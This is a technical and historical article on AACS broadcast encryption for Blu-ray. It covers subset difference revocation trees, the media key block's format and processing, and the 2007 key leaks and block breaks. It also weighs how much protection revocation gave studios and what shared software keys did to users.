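If the licensing body assigns all of a manufacturer's players to one branch, it can revoke them together at the price of a single revocation. In the small example, excluding devices 4 to 7 takes one entry, for "0-7 except 4-7". In a large tree, a single entry could exclude millions of players. Naor and colleagues proved more generally that after removing any *m* separate groups of the subset difference scheme, the sender can cover everyone else with at most 3m − 1 groups. (Both tree schemes also allow the sender to split a group into two parts of similar size, which helps in tracing a captured decoder.)

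The licensing body has to plan the tree before it issues the first keys. It can't give a revoked leaf to a new device, because the pirates already have that leaf's keys. Lotspiech and colleagues therefore advised designers to estimate how many devices the system will ever have, and considered 32 levels, or about 4 billion leaves, ample for most systems. Each revocation also adds to every later header because, as Martin points out, no one-time operation can remove a stateless device.

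Unused leaves can add many entries if the designer treats them as revoked. Bhattacherjee and Sarkar consider a system with 65,537 devices, one more than a power of two, of which 128 are revoked. A tree with exactly that many leaves needs about 160 entries on average. If the designer rounds the tree up to 131,072 leaves and treats the unused ones as revoked, the average rises to about 38,000.

But that calculation is for unused leaves scattered at random. Naor and colleagues proposed assigning leaves in order, so that the unused ones are adjacent and the sender can exclude them as at most 17 branches. They recommended treating unused leaves as revoked for services where a new subscriber shouldn't be able to decrypt old recordings. Disc systems must instead treat unused leaves as permitted, since a player sold next year should play discs made today. These leaves then add nothing to the header.

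### Public-key versions

In both schemes as described so far, whoever prepares the header needs the groups' secret keys. The licensing body doesn't have to store them all, because it can compute every label from a single master secret. Anyone who stole that secret could decrypt everything, so Naor and colleagues suggested splitting it among several servers. With public-key encryption, the sender would need no secrets, so the licensing body could let untrusted parties prepare headers.

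The obvious way to do this is to publish a public key for every group. For 2^31 devices, that means more than 4 billion public keys with complete subtree, and about 30 times as many with subset difference. Naor and colleagues left open how to compress them.

In 2002, Dodis and Fazio solved it in *Public Key Broadcast Encryption for Stateless Receivers* by using hierarchical identity-based encryption. In this kind of encryption, any name can serve as a public key, including a node's position in a tree. The holder of a node's secret key can compute the secret keys of the nodes below it but not of those above, which is the same downward derivation that G provides. The sender needs only one short public key for the whole system, and the numbers of header entries and stored keys remain of the same order as before.

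At the time, however, each encrypted entry grew longer with the depth of the node in the tree. This brought the header back to the order of r log N, and Dodis and Fazio considered complete subtree slightly preferable until someone found a more compact form of encryption.

Lee, Koo and colleagues (2013), in *Public-Key Revocation and Tracing Schemes with Subset Difference Methods Revisited*, designed a form of public-key encryption that addresses all members of a group except one, which is close to what "*i* except *j*" requires. They combined it with the subset difference and layered schemes. In their version, anyone with the public key can also run the procedure for tracing a pirate decoder.

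## What a Blu-ray player does with the media key block

AACS applies the subset difference scheme through a file on every protected disc, the media key block (MKB). AACS LA's *Introduction and Common Cryptographic Elements Book* (2012) defines the MKB's format for all AACS media, and AACS LA's *Blu-ray Disc Pre-recorded Book* (2012) specifies where the file goes on a factory-made Blu-ray disc. Each disc has two copies of the MKB in separate directories, so a player that can't read one can use the other.

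The block is a sequence of records, which the player processes from first to last. Each record starts with its type and length, so a player can skip types it doesn't recognise. An ordinary block contains these:

| Record | Contents | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Type and version | The kind of block and its version number | Shows which of two blocks is newer |
| Host revocation list | Revoked playback programs | Computer drives check programs against it |
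| Drive revocation list | Revoked computer drives | Playback programs check drives against it |
| Verify media key | A partly known value, encrypted with the media key | The player can test its result |
| Subset-difference index | A lookup table | Shortens the player's search |
| Explicit subset-difference | The groups in the cover, 5 bytes each | The player finds its group |
| Media key data | The media key encrypted for each group, 16 bytes each | The player decrypts one entry |
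| End of block | AACS LA's signature | The player checks who made the block |

Version numbers start at 1, and AACS LA raises the number each time it changes the revocations. (Discs can also carry a unified media key block, a separate header for later players that gives different groups different versions of the film.)

### Finding the right group

Every player has a 31-bit device number that describes the path from the top of the tree to the player's leaf, with 0 for a left branch and 1 for a right branch. In the eight-device tree used earlier, device 2 has the three-bit number 010. The numbers of all devices below a node begin with the same bits. Below node 0-3 they begin with 0, and below node 2-3 they begin with 01.

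A group of the form "everything below *u* except what is below *v*" is therefore a statement about how numbers begin. The group "0-3 except 2" contains every device whose number begins with 0 but isn't 010. To test this, the player uses two masks, each a row of ones followed by zeros. It compares the bits where the mask has a one and ignores those where it has a zero. If D is the player's number, uv is the path to *v*, and m_u and m_v are the masks, the player belongs to the group when

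(D AND m_u) = (uv AND m_u) and (D AND m_v) ≠ (uv AND m_v)

The left half tests whether the player is below *u*, and the right half whether it is outside the branch below *v*. One path serves for both because *u* lies on the way to *v*. For "0-3 except 2", the path is 010, m_u is 100 and m_v is 111:

| Device | Number | Below *u*? | Below *v*? | In the group? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | Yes | No | Yes |
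| 2 | 010 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 6 | 110 | No | No | No |

In the real format, an extra bit in each number marks where the path ends, so the mask for *v* isn't stored separately. Each group takes four bytes for the path and one for the length of the other mask.

The player tests each group in turn until it finds the one it belongs to. If it finds no match in the list, it must treat itself as revoked. As with CPRM, the manufacturer decides what the owner then sees, and AACS LA again suggests a diagnostic code for a service technician. For players that receive regular updates, AACS LA wants the switch to a newer version to be as seamless as possible.

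In CPRM, an innocent player could also be left unable to derive the media key because its keys had been revoked along with those of other players. In AACS, this can happen only if the player has the same set of device keys as a compromised player, which AACS LA's licence allows in some cases. Tampering with a revoked player to make it ignore its revocation doesn't help, because its device keys don't lead to any of the processing keys used in the block.

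### 253 device keys and 22 levels

The player decrypts the entry for its group with the group's processing key, which it computes from one of its device keys. The 2012 book on common elements doesn't give the number of device keys, which it says may vary with the type of media. Sui took the figure of 253 device keys from an AACS specification and inferred that the tree has 22 levels, but found no authoritative statement of the tree's size.

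An appendix to AACS LA's book supports that inference. It contains a short program that lists the positions of a player's device keys in a tree of any height. For a tree with *h* levels, the program lists *h* keys for groups that start at the top, *h* − 1 for groups that start one level down, and so on to 1, for a total of h(h + 1)/2. The total is exactly 253 for 22 levels and would be 496 for all 31 levels that the device number allows. According to the appendix, most AACS applications need fewer keys than that because AACS LA doesn't issue keys for the largest branches.

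A reader's comment on Felten's blog put the number of separate trees at 512, which matches the arithmetic. A 31-bit number allows 2^31 positions and a 22-level tree holds 2^22, so there is room for 2^9, or 512, trees. This number doesn't appear in AACS LA's book, and not all the trees need be in use. The program lists no key for a whole tree, which fits the commenter's description of a reserved leaf in each tree.

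A set of 253 keys takes up about 4 kilobytes, half of what a single 31-level tree would require. A player doesn't have to store each key's position, because it can calculate the positions from its device number.

### From device key to media key

AACS's version of the generator G is called AES-G3. It takes a device key *k* and a published constant *s*, and uses AES decryption three times:

| Output | Formula | Result |
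|---|---|---|
| Left | AES-decrypt(k, s) XOR s | Device key for the left child |
| Middle | AES-decrypt(k, s + 1) XOR (s + 1) | Processing key for the current node |
| Right | AES-decrypt(k, s + 2) XOR (s + 2) | Device key for the right child |

The player starts with the stored device key that belongs to the same *u* and lies on the path to *v*. Each further bit of the path determines which output of AES-G3 the player takes next, the left for a 0 and the right for a 1. At the end of the path, the player takes the middle output, which is the processing key. Device 0, which stores the device key for node 2-3, needs two rounds to reach the processing key for "0-3 except 2", as in the earlier example.

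In a 22-level tree, this takes at most 22 rounds. The player needs only one of the three outputs in each round, so it can finish with at most 22 AES operations, compared with more than a billion to decrypt a 25-gigabyte film.

The groups and the encrypted media keys are in the same order, so if the player's group is the 23rd in the list, it decrypts the 23rd entry. With K for the processing key, C for the entry and uv for the group's path number, padded with zeros to 16 bytes, the media key is

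Km = AES-decrypt(K, C) XOR uv

The player can check the media key it has computed by using it to decrypt the value in the "verify media key" record. If the key is correct, half of the decrypted value is a fixed 8-byte pattern. A wrong key has a 1 in 2^64 chance of producing that pattern.

This test doesn't show who made the block. Anyone who had extracted a processing key could choose a media key and build a block that passed the test on every player in that key's group. AACS LA therefore signs the whole block, and the player must refuse to use the media key if the signature is wrong or missing. The signature became compulsory for all devices only in the February 2006 version of the specification, a few months before the first discs went on sale.

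The player computes the volume unique key from the media key and uses it to decrypt the title key. If a disc has extras that require an online connection, a server can send the player a newer MKB along with the key for the extras. The player then XORs the media keys from the two blocks, so it can open the extras only if neither block revokes it.

### Key Conversion Data

For some players, the decrypted entry is only a media key precursor, Kmp. They need another 16 bytes from the disc, the Key Conversion Data (KCD), to complete the calculation:

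Km = AES-G(Kmp, KCD)

AACS LA requires disc factories to store the KCD so that drives in ordinary computers can't read it. On Blu-ray discs, it is stored in a special mark. The keys that need the KCD go into players that are neither computer-based nor subject to the AACS licence's regular renewal scheme, so a typical living-room player has them.

If somebody extracts device keys from such a player and uses them in a computer program, the program can decrypt the precursor but can't get the KCD from the drive. AACS LA says the mechanism is meant to stop the direct use of stolen keys in a different type of device.

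KCD limits the use of device keys stolen from living-room players, but not of those stolen from computer playback programs. A program's device keys yield the media key directly, so a pirate can use them in any device that can read the disc. That makes playback programs a more attractive source of keys than living-room players. The protection also depends on computer drives remaining unable to read the mark.

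Both types of player have to arrive at the same media key, since they decrypt the same film. AACS LA can ensure this by choosing the precursor and the KCD and computing the media key from them. It can't choose the media key first and work back to a matching precursor, because AES-G is one-way. It must also keep the two types in different groups, because each entry decrypts to only one value, either the precursor or the media key.

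Some blocks don't use KCD, so a player designed for it first tests the decrypted value against the "verify media key" record. If the value passes, the player uses it unchanged as the media key. Otherwise, it applies the KCD. These players need the record, but other players can ignore it.

### The size of the block

Each group adds 21 bytes to the block, 5 to identify the group and 16 for the encrypted media key. AACS LA puts the average at 1.28 groups per revocation, slightly above the 1.25 that Naor and colleagues found in their simulations. At AACS LA's average, 1,000 revocations require 1,280 groups, which take up about 27 kilobytes.

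If AACS does use 512 separate trees, each needs at least one entry even when none of its players are revoked, so a block that revoked no players would take about 11 kilobytes. With 1,000 revocations scattered at random, most trees contain a revoked player anyway, and the total stays at about 27 kilobytes, which fits easily on a Blu-ray disc. Players must be able to process blocks larger than one megabyte, and by AACS LA's average, one megabyte is enough for about 39,000 revocations.

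AACS LA compares the MKB to a certificate revocation list, the usual tool for revocation in public-key systems. Each device in these systems has a certificate, a signed statement of its identity and public key, and the authority publishes a list of certificates that others should no longer accept. According to AACS LA, the MKB is "of the same order" of size as such a list, so the subset difference scheme has equivalent revocation power.

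The media key block also contains two certificate revocation lists, one for computer drives and one for playback programs. Each entry in these lists takes 8 bytes, while revoking a set of device keys takes 27 on average. However, a certificate revocation list has an effect only if another device checks it, whereas a player whose device keys are revoked can't compute the media key even if no other device checks.

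### Certificates for drives and playback programs

A single manufacturer controls everything between the disc and the screen in a living-room player, but in a computer the drive reads the disc and a separate program, which AACS LA calls the host, decrypts the film. The owner can replace either one. For instance, a drive could send a false volume ID, or an unlicensed program could request the real ID from the drive.

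AACS LA therefore gives every licensed drive and program a certificate with a 6-byte identifier, a public key and AACS LA's signature. Before the program can obtain the volume ID, the two authenticate each other:

1. The drive and the program each compare the version number of the disc's MKB with that of the revocation list they have stored, and use the newer list.
2. The program sends its certificate and a random number. The drive checks the certificate's signature and looks for the program's identifier in the host revocation list.
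3. The drive sends its own certificate and a random number, and the program checks them against the drive revocation list in the same way.
4. Each signs the other's random number together with a fresh value of its own. The signature proves that it holds the private key for its certificate.
5. From the two fresh values, both compute a shared secret, the bus key.

The drive then sends the volume ID with a code computed from the bus key, so the program can detect any alteration. The April 2005 version of the specification had only one-way authentication. In February 2006, AACS LA made it mutual and added the host revocation list.

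Sui found several weaknesses in the mutual version. One allows an unknown key-share attack, in which two parties end up with the same secret key but one of them is mistaken about the other's identity. Sui proposed a modified protocol and gave a proof of its security.

This system requires drives and programs to store data from one disc to the next, unlike the calculation of the media key. A drive must keep the newest host revocation list it has verified, and a program must keep the newest drive revocation list it has verified. On standard Blu-ray discs, the factory writes the host list and the version record five times into an area near the start of the disc, so the drive doesn't need to search the main MKB for the list. If the drive finds a newer list there, it must store it before ejecting the disc.

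The drive must reserve at least 32 kilobytes for the list, enough for about 4,000 entries. One entry can cover up to 65,536 consecutive identifiers, so AACS LA can revoke a large batch of certificates with a single entry. AACS LA can make the list longer than 32 kilobytes, but drives may ignore the excess.

Once the drive has stored the list from a new disc, it refuses the revoked program for older discs too, including those that played the day before. If the owner never inserts a newer disc, the drive keeps accepting the program.

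| | Revoking device keys | Revoking a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| What AACS LA revokes | A player's ability to compute media keys | A drive or playback program |
| What stops the device | It can't compute the media key | The other party refuses to cooperate |
| Older discs | Still play | No longer play once the other party has stored the list |
| Average space on the disc | About 27 bytes | 8 bytes or less |

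A licensed playback program has both device keys and a certificate, and AACS LA can revoke either. Revoking the certificate is less effective, because somebody can modify a drive to skip the certificate check. Originally, even an unmodified drive sent the encrypted film to an unauthorised program and withheld only the volume ID and a few other identifiers.

After 2006, AACS LA added bus encryption, in which the drive encrypts the film's data a second time on its way to the program. The drive does this whether or not a program has authenticated itself, so an unauthorised program receives data it can't use. Drives with bus encryption don't work with programs that lack it. Older drives don't have it, but AACS LA requires newer programs to work with them. Discs made before bus encryption was introduced don't use it either.

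## Revocation reaches only new discs: why it came later than key extraction

AACS LA revokes players through the media key block (MKB) on new discs, so revocation protects only the discs pressed with the new block. Discs already in shops and homes keep their old block, and if a leaked key can decrypt an entry in it, that key will always unlock the disc.

Whether a leaked key can decrypt a disc depends on the block the disc carries, not on the film's release date. A key leaked in February can decrypt a film released in June if the factory pressed the discs in April with the old block.

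AACS LA's *AACS Adopter Agreement* (2022), the licence for player manufacturers, uses "expire" to mean revoke and defines it as taking steps to invalidate keys so that they can't decrypt protected content. This definition overstates the effect of revocation, because an expired key still decrypts every disc with an older Media Key Block.

A recall takes a player away from its owner, and a remote command disables it. Neither would stop somebody who has already copied the player's keys into a computer program, because the program doesn't need the player. Forward-only revocation stops the program from decrypting new discs, wherever it is running, but not older ones.

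An online certificate check can protect old material too. If a server checks a device's certificate at every request, it can refuse all of the device's requests as soon as the authority revokes the certificate. This requires a connection and a server that holds something the pirate can't get elsewhere. A player needs no server to decrypt a film on a disc, because the disc and the player's keys are enough.

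AACS has one exception, the host revocation list, which a computer drive copies from a new disc and then applies to old discs too. Users of Doom9, a video conversion forum, have given different accounts of when the drive copies the list. In the thread *Public MKBs*, started by Eneri (2016), one user wrote that a drive stores it only when a program tries to authenticate. In MrJ's thread *Database of Discs and the associated AACS version?*, a user replied that in tests many drives had stored it as soon as the disc was inserted.

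Either way, the effect is limited to that drive and that program's certificate. The leaked device keys still decrypt the old blocks.

### Ninety-eight days in 2007

Hackers obtained the first AACS keys by inspecting the memory of running software players. Keys for individual films were circulating by the end of December 2006, and somebody published a processing key on 13 February 2007. According to Felten, all existing discs seemed to have entries under the same 512 processing keys, so this one key could open every disc on sale. The first discs it couldn't open came out 98 days after its publication.

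| Date in 2007 | Event | Days since the processing key appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 13 February | A hacker publishes the processing key | 0 |
| 24 February | A forum user posts a device key from WinDVD | 11 |
| 6 April | InterVideo announces an updated WinDVD | 52 |
| 16 April | AACS LA announces the revocation | 62 |
| 17 May | SlySoft releases a program that copies the new discs | 93 |
| 22 May | Discs with the new block go on sale | 98 |
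| 23 May | Somebody publishes a processing key for the new block | 99 |

AACS LA needed little time to discover the leak or trace its source, because the hackers published the keys themselves. Felten calculated that the processing key alone narrowed the source to about 0.2 percent of all possible players, and the hackers published the device key with the name of the program it came from.

Most of the delay came from the notice period. *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007), a post on the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, explains that the licence gave manufacturers ninety days' notice before AACS LA revoked their keys, so that they could update their products. If the full period applied and ran until the discs went on sale on 22 May, AACS LA must have given notice by 21 February, within eight days of the processing key's publication and before anybody had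 posted the WinDVD device key. This is plausible, because AACS LA had known since January that hackers were attacking software players.

The manufacturers used the notice period to rewrite their players. If they had changed only the keys, attackers could have repeated the same analysis and extracted the new ones. Princeton CITP's *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* (2007) argues that the programs needed substantial restructuring, which takes much longer than issuing keys, and mentions reports that studios had postponed some releases until this was done. A reader of the post countered that commercial tools made the restructuring easy, and that coordinating studios, AACS LA, software makers and disc factories took up the time. The dates don't show which explanation is right, because both activities fell within the ninety days.

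AACS LA's *Response to Reports of Attacks on AACS Technology* (16 April 2007) announced that AACS LA had expired the keys of certain software players and told users to install an online update. The update was deliberately released before the new discs so that, as AACS LA explained, manufacturers could make sure customers had updated their players before the discs arrived. Without the update, honest users would have been unable to play the new discs.

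Michael Ayers, AACS LA's chairman, said the WinDVD update blocked access to the program's inner workings (Fox News, 2015; the web page is dated much later than the events it reports). He added that "we fully expect there will be future attempts" and that AACS LA could respond to them the same way, by replacing the keys.

The studios also had to obtain the new block, have discs pressed with it and ship them. These steps set a minimum delay, though no public source dates them individually for the May releases. Jin and Lotspiech observed that content owners order blocks long before the discs appear in shops. They raised this as a problem for tracing, because nobody can wait for the results of one block before ordering the next. The same supply chain also delays revocation. Princeton CITP estimated that even with a shorter notice period, the whole process would take at least several weeks.

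A few customers got hold of the May discs early and confirmed that the old keys no longer worked. But on 17 May, five days before the official release, SlySoft, a company in Antigua that sold copying software, broke the new block with an update to its program AnyDVD. TV Technology's *Latest AACS copy protection for HD home video already cracked* reports that the update worked on an early copy of *The Matrix* trilogy. SlySoft had apparently extracted a key from a different player and kept it secret until AACS LA had revoked all the others.

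AACS LA then had to start again, and this time it was harder to tell which player the key came from, because SlySoft's key was inside its program AnyDVD and nobody had announced the source. Princeton CITP expected AACS LA to identify the player by examining AnyDVD, and then to wait another ninety days.

### Later blocks, from 2007 to the present

For the next two years, posts on Doom9 and SlySoft's forum show when several blocks were released and when they were broken. Some of the release dates are first sightings, so they may be a few days late.

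| Block version | First discs | First known break | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 April 2006 | 13 February 2007 | 301 days |
| 3 | 22 May 2007 | 17 May 2007 | −5 days |
| 4 | No date recorded | 30 October 2007 | Unknown |
| 7 | 6 April 2008 | 11 April 2008 | 5 days |
| 8 | 26 August 2008 | 26 August 2008 | 0 days |
| 9 | About 3 September 2008 | 20 March 2009 | About 198 days |
| 10 | No date recorded | 20 March 2009 | Unknown |
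| 12 | 9 October 2008 | 6 April 2009 | 179 days |

The long gap for version 1 is weak evidence of how well the system resisted attack, since at first there were few discs and players to attack. Versions 3, 7 and 8 gave almost no protection. In slides for a December 2007 talk at a Chaos Computer Club congress, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wrote that SlySoft was "breaking MKBs faster than AACS-LA can update them".

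Versions 9 and 12 seem to have held for at most about six months each. The break dates for versions 7 and 8 come from SlySoft's forum and show when AnyDVD could copy the discs, while those for versions 9 and 10 show when somebody posted processing keys in public. SlySoft had a commercial reason to keep its keys secret, so AnyDVD may have opened version 9 and 10 discs much earlier.

After 2009 the record of breaks stops, while AACS LA went on issuing blocks. By March 2018 a contributor to Eneri's thread, known as candela, had collected versions 1 to 64 and found only eight numbers that AACS LA had apparently never used. That makes 56 blocks in about twelve years, or one every two and a half months on average. Candela then recorded when newer versions turned up and which playback programs' certificates they revoked:

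| Block version | Reported | Host certificates newly revoked |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | 19 June 2018 | 1 |
| 66 | 20 November 2018 | 2 |
| 68 | 11 March 2019 | 45 |
| 70 | 4 July 2019 | 1 |
| 72 | 15 October 2019 | 9 |
| 76 | 5 April 2020 | 1 |
| 77 | 24 June 2022 | 1 |

The list of revoked drives did not change between versions 64 and 77. Candela didn't compare the part of the block that revokes device keys, so version 71, which has the same certificate lists as version 70, may still have revoked device keys. Version 78 appeared in August 2022, and enthusiasts' lists now go up to version 82 but don't date the latest ones.

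The version number has also become a less precise guide to which devices are revoked. According to *AACS versions and revisions*, a post by mike admin on the forum of the disc-copying program MakeMKV, ordinary Blu-ray discs use AACS 1.0, while ultra-high-definition discs use 2.0 or, since May 2018, 2.1. Each of these branches has its own revocations, so a device revoked by version 61 in one branch can still work in another.

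Nobody seems to have published dates for breaks of these later blocks, so the gap can't be calculated, but there are signs that it was often short or negative. In October 2016 a contributor to Eneri's thread said they had posted a program's private key on the forum "some time ago", and the key's certificate was still valid as of version 61, although version 62 was already out. The MakeMKV post lists AACS 1.0 as fully supported, but by then copying programs could also draw on databases of keys for individual films, so their success doesn't show that anybody had fresh device keys.

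### What share of new films is protected?

A simple model shows how much the delay matters. Suppose that studios release films at a steady rate, and that pirates break each new block E months after its first discs go on sale. AACS LA needs L months from the break to get discs with the next block into shops. Films released in the first E months of this cycle are closed to pirates on the day they come out, and films released in the following L months are open from the start. The share of films closed at release is

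E / (E + L)

If pirates already have a working key when the new discs arrive, E and the share are both zero, however quickly AACS LA responds.

The formula gives 301 / (301 + 98), or about 75 percent, for version 1 and zero for version 3. Version 7 lasted five days before it was broken, and discs with version 8 came 137 days later, so the share for that cycle is 5 / 142, or 3.5 percent.

The next cycle doesn't fit the model, because version 9 appeared about eight days after SlySoft had broken version 8, far too soon for AACS LA to have prepared it in response. AACS LA must have ordered the block earlier, either because of an older leak or as part of a regular renewal. The time between a break and the next block can therefore be much shorter than AACS LA's real response time.

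Counting days over a fixed period avoids this problem. In the year from 6 April 2008, new releases were closed for the first five days and, if the public dates for versions 9 to 12 are right, again from early September until the following April. That is about 220 days, or 60 percent of the year. If SlySoft could open the later blocks from the start, the figure falls to about 1 percent. There is too little evidence to tell which figure is right.

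Even the favourable figure counts only protection on the day of release. When pirates break a block, they can also decrypt every film already sold with it. A film's protection therefore ranges from nearly E months, if it is released just after the new block, to almost none, if it is released just before the break. None of the films in the table above remained protected against the leaked keys.

### Do early sales make up for it?

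Defenders of revocation can reply that this temporary protection is still worth having, because a film earns most of its money soon after release. In January 2007, Felten modeled this by assuming that the value of protecting a disc falls exponentially after release, with a time constant S that he called the disc's commercial lifetime. If attackers need C days on average to compromise another player, studios keep about C / (C + S) of the value that perfect protection would bring.

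Felten guessed that C would be measured in weeks and S in months. If C were three weeks and S three months, the studios would keep about a fifth. A reader thought this too pessimistic for the studios, because no film in the DVD top ten at the time had been there for more than five weeks, and suggested a lifetime of two or three weeks.

Felten's model has no response delay: AACS LA can exclude a compromised player from future discs as soon as an attacker uses it. His assumption about sales can be added to the cycle described above. The share of value that studios keep is then

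(E − S(1 − e^(−E/S))) / (E + L)

With a response time L of three months, roughly that of 2007, this gives:

| Time until the next break (E) | Films closed at release | Value kept if S is half a month | Value kept if S is three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 5% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| 1 month | 25% | 14% | 4% |
| 3 months | 50% | 42% | 18% |
| 6 months | 67% | 61% | 38% |

The reply is right when a block lasts for months. If versions 9 and 12 did hold for half a year, most films released in the first few months had made most of their sales before the break. But films released while a leaked key is in use can be decrypted during their most valuable weeks, so for them the importance of early sales counts against revocation. With gaps like those of versions 3, 7 and 8, revocation protects almost nothing for the studios.

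A faster response would have made little difference. If AACS LA had cut its response time L from three months to one, a five-day block would still have preserved only about 2 percent of the value, even with the shorter commercial lifetime. The time until the next break matters more, and pirates can reduce that to zero by keeping a key in reserve.

In Felten's model, attackers seldom accumulate several compromised players, and their best strategy is to hold back a new key until enough discs have come out to make using it worthwhile. SlySoft did hold back a key, but used it as soon as the new discs appeared. Felten assumed that attackers want to cost the studios as much as possible, whereas SlySoft was selling a program that its customers expected to work on new films. That May, *Latest AACS key cracked a week before release* (2007), a message to a cryptography mailing list, asked what happens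 to Felten's model when C, the average time between compromises, drops below zero. C can't be negative, but the time from the discs' release to the break was negative because SlySoft had done the work in advance.

All these figures cover only the income that depends on protection. Ian G (2007), in *Was a mistake made in the design of AACS?*, objected that Felten seemed to assume that all revenue stops when somebody announces a break, although DVDs had gone on selling. The objection is partly a misunderstanding, because Felten counted only the extra revenue due to AACS, but he did assume that a break ends all of that extra revenue at once. Another of Felten's readers argued that copying remains inconvenient for most buyers. If so, some of the extra revenue survives, and both the leak and the revocation matter less than the table suggests.

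### Revoking before a leak, or not at all

AACS LA can avoid waiting for a leak by replacing keys on a schedule. *Proactive forced renewal of content protection implementations*, a patent by Michael Ripley and Brendan Traw of Intel (2008), describes a system that revokes keys at regular intervals as well as after a known compromise. The scheduled revocations don't have to wait for anyone to discover a compromise, attribute it and give notice, and they can also retire keys that pirates have been using in secret.

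AACS applies regular renewal mainly to software players. When a manufacturer replaces a player's device key through an update, AACS LA's current licence, from 2022, also requires the player to receive the other updates designed for it. This keeps new keys out of old versions of the program that hackers already know how to break.

Scheduled renewal helps more when the interval is shorter. If AACS LA relied on it alone and replaced the keys every T months, the share of films closed at release would be E / T, as long as the break came before the next renewal. A reader of Princeton CITP's blog believed that software players' keys expired every 18 months. At that interval, a block that lasted one month would protect 6 percent of releases, while answering the leak within three months would protect 25 percent. Renewal at such long intervals mainly helps against undetected leaks.

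AACS LA may also have reason not to revoke a key it knows about. Freedom to Tinker, the blog where Felten's posts appeared, described an attacker who keeps a player's device keys secret and publishes only the title keys of selected films. Once AACS LA revokes the device keys, they are useless for new releases, and the attacker loses little by publishing them. Anyone could then decrypt all the older discs, including those whose title keys had never leaked.

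AACS LA would therefore have to weigh protecting upcoming films against exposing the whole existing catalogue. The blog predicted that it would revoke less readily than one might think, and that attackers would exploit this by publishing title keys just slowly enough to avoid a revocation. AACS LA had no such reason to hesitate in February 2007, because the published processing key could already decrypt every disc on sale.

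## Who is hit when a shared key is revoked: software players and their users

In 2007 AACS LA could not revoke the keys of a single copy of WinDVD, because all copies of the same version contained the same device keys. When it revoked those keys, the hackers' copies and paying customers' copies lost access to new discs together.

The smallest unit that the licensing body can revoke in the subset difference tree is one leaf. Each leaf stands for a set of device keys, which AACS LA's book on common elements allows to be either unique to one device or shared by many. If a million copies of a program use the same set, they all occupy one leaf and compute the same processing keys, so no media key block (MKB) can exclude one copy and admit the rest.

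Shared keys therefore bring back the collateral damage that the tree was designed to avoid. Suppose a million people use a program and 90 percent of them update it before AACS LA revokes the old keys. The other 100,000 copies can't play new discs, even though their users did nothing wrong. A key table with 16 columns would disable fewer than 100,000 innocent players out of 100 million, even after as many revocations as the table has rows.

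By contrast, each hardware player has its own set of keys, which AACS LA can revoke without revoking any other player's, according to AACS LA's Michael Ayers, quoted by CDRinfo in 2007. A reader of Princeton CITP's blog suspected that in practice all players of one model shared a key. The licence makes this unlikely for players that can't be updated, because it allows shared keys only in products that can be updated.

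### What the licence allows

Under the clause reproduced in Law Insider's *Shared Keys*, a manufacturer that wants to share keys must order sets that AACS LA has designated for that purpose. Its products must support proactive renewal, in which the manufacturer replaces the keys on a schedule. They must also be able to receive updates after AACS LA has revoked their keys, so that a user who missed the renewal deadline can still recover.

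AACS LA's 2022 licence treats the two kinds of keys differently when something goes wrong:

| | Unique device keys | Shared device keys |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest set that AACS LA can revoke | One player | Every player or copy with the same keys |
| Misuse that justifies revocation | Somebody used that player to extract or distribute keys | Somebody used any one of the players to do so |
| The same keys turn up in another device | Grounds for revocation | Normal, within the sharing rules |
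| Delay before discs with the new block go on sale, if the manufacturer consents | None fixed, but AACS LA may grant up to 90 days | 90 days, which AACS LA may extend by up to 90 more |

When it revokes a shared key, AACS LA holds back the new block for 60 days, and licensees then wait another 30 days before selling discs that contain it. Meanwhile, the manufacturer must try in good faith to replace the keys in a "substantial majority" of the affected products. Studios can keep selling discs with the old block.

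Under these terms, much of the delay in revoking a software player comes from sharing keys. AACS LA could revoke a single living-room player sooner, although disc factories would still need time to press and ship the new discs. Manufacturers in 2007 had an interim licence whose terms may have differed, but the notice period that Princeton CITP described was also ninety days and served the same purpose.

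The 2022 licence allows AACS LA to revoke keys only on specific grounds, for example that somebody has cloned, stolen or published them, or that a court or government authority (the licence mentions the US National Security Agency by name) has ordered their revocation. AACS LA can also act before a leak if a product has a confirmed vulnerability, somebody can demonstrate a working exploit, and hackers seem about to use it.

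The manufacturer can usually object and take the matter to arbitration, which the arbitrator should try to complete within a month. After a revocation caused by a leak, the manufacturer must certify that the new block stops its product. It must normally also pay for an expert report on how the keys could have leaked.

### Why manufacturers shared keys

Software makers don't seem to have explained publicly why they chose shared keys, but an obvious practical reason is that a software company prepares one master version and copies it onto discs or a download server. Unique keys would require it to treat each customer's copy separately, for instance by sending the keys when the customer first goes online. The 2022 licence provides for products that are sold without device keys and download them this way, so unique keys for software are at least possible.

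Giving each copy of WinDVD unique keys would have provided only limited protection. Hackers found WinDVD's keys by inspecting the memory of the running program, and the same method would have worked on any copy of that version. If AACS LA had revoked one copy's keys, the hackers could have extracted another set from a second copy. AACS LA would then have had to either revoke copies one at a time, after each extraction, or revoke the whole version and harm the same customers as when it revoked the shared keys.

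Unique keys are more useful when each one is hard to extract, as may be the case if an attacker has to take a chip apart. Revoking a single player then wastes the work the attacker did to get its key.

### What users had to do in 2007

Corel, which then published WinDVD, released the update on 6 April. Its message to customers, reposted on a forum by matome (*Mandatory WinDVD software patch*, 2007), described the update as a security update that would let them continue to enjoy the latest discs. *Hackers v Hollywood, Round 2* (Los Angeles Times, 2007) pointed out that the update gave users no extra protection against viruses or spyware. It closed some of the routes hackers had used to reach the keys, so customers had to install it just to keep what they had already paid for.

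The newspaper expected a similar update for PowerDVD, a rival program by CyberLink that hackers also claimed to have cracked. The digital rights group EFF quoted the newspaper's reporter Jon Healey, who called revoking software "a blunt instrument" that would affect everyone who used WinDVD or PowerDVD, whether or not they had traded pirated films.

The updates were free, as Princeton CITP noted, and a user who installed one before buying a new disc would have noticed little else.

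Accounts differ on what happened to users who didn't update. Charron, in *First AACS Blu-Ray/HD-DVD Key Revoked*, quoted a warning from the WinDVD release that playback of protected HD DVD and Blu-ray discs would be disabled without the update. But a commenter on Princeton CITP's blog wrote that existing discs would still play.

If AACS LA revoked only the device keys, the commenter was right, since the old keys still worked with the old blocks. If it also revoked the old version's certificate, a drive that had stored the new revocation list would refuse the program for every protected disc. The EFF's account fits the second case better, because it describes users whose software would be disabled once they inserted a new disc. It isn't clear which happened, and nobody seems to have published how many people were affected. In either case, users could fix the problem by installing the update.

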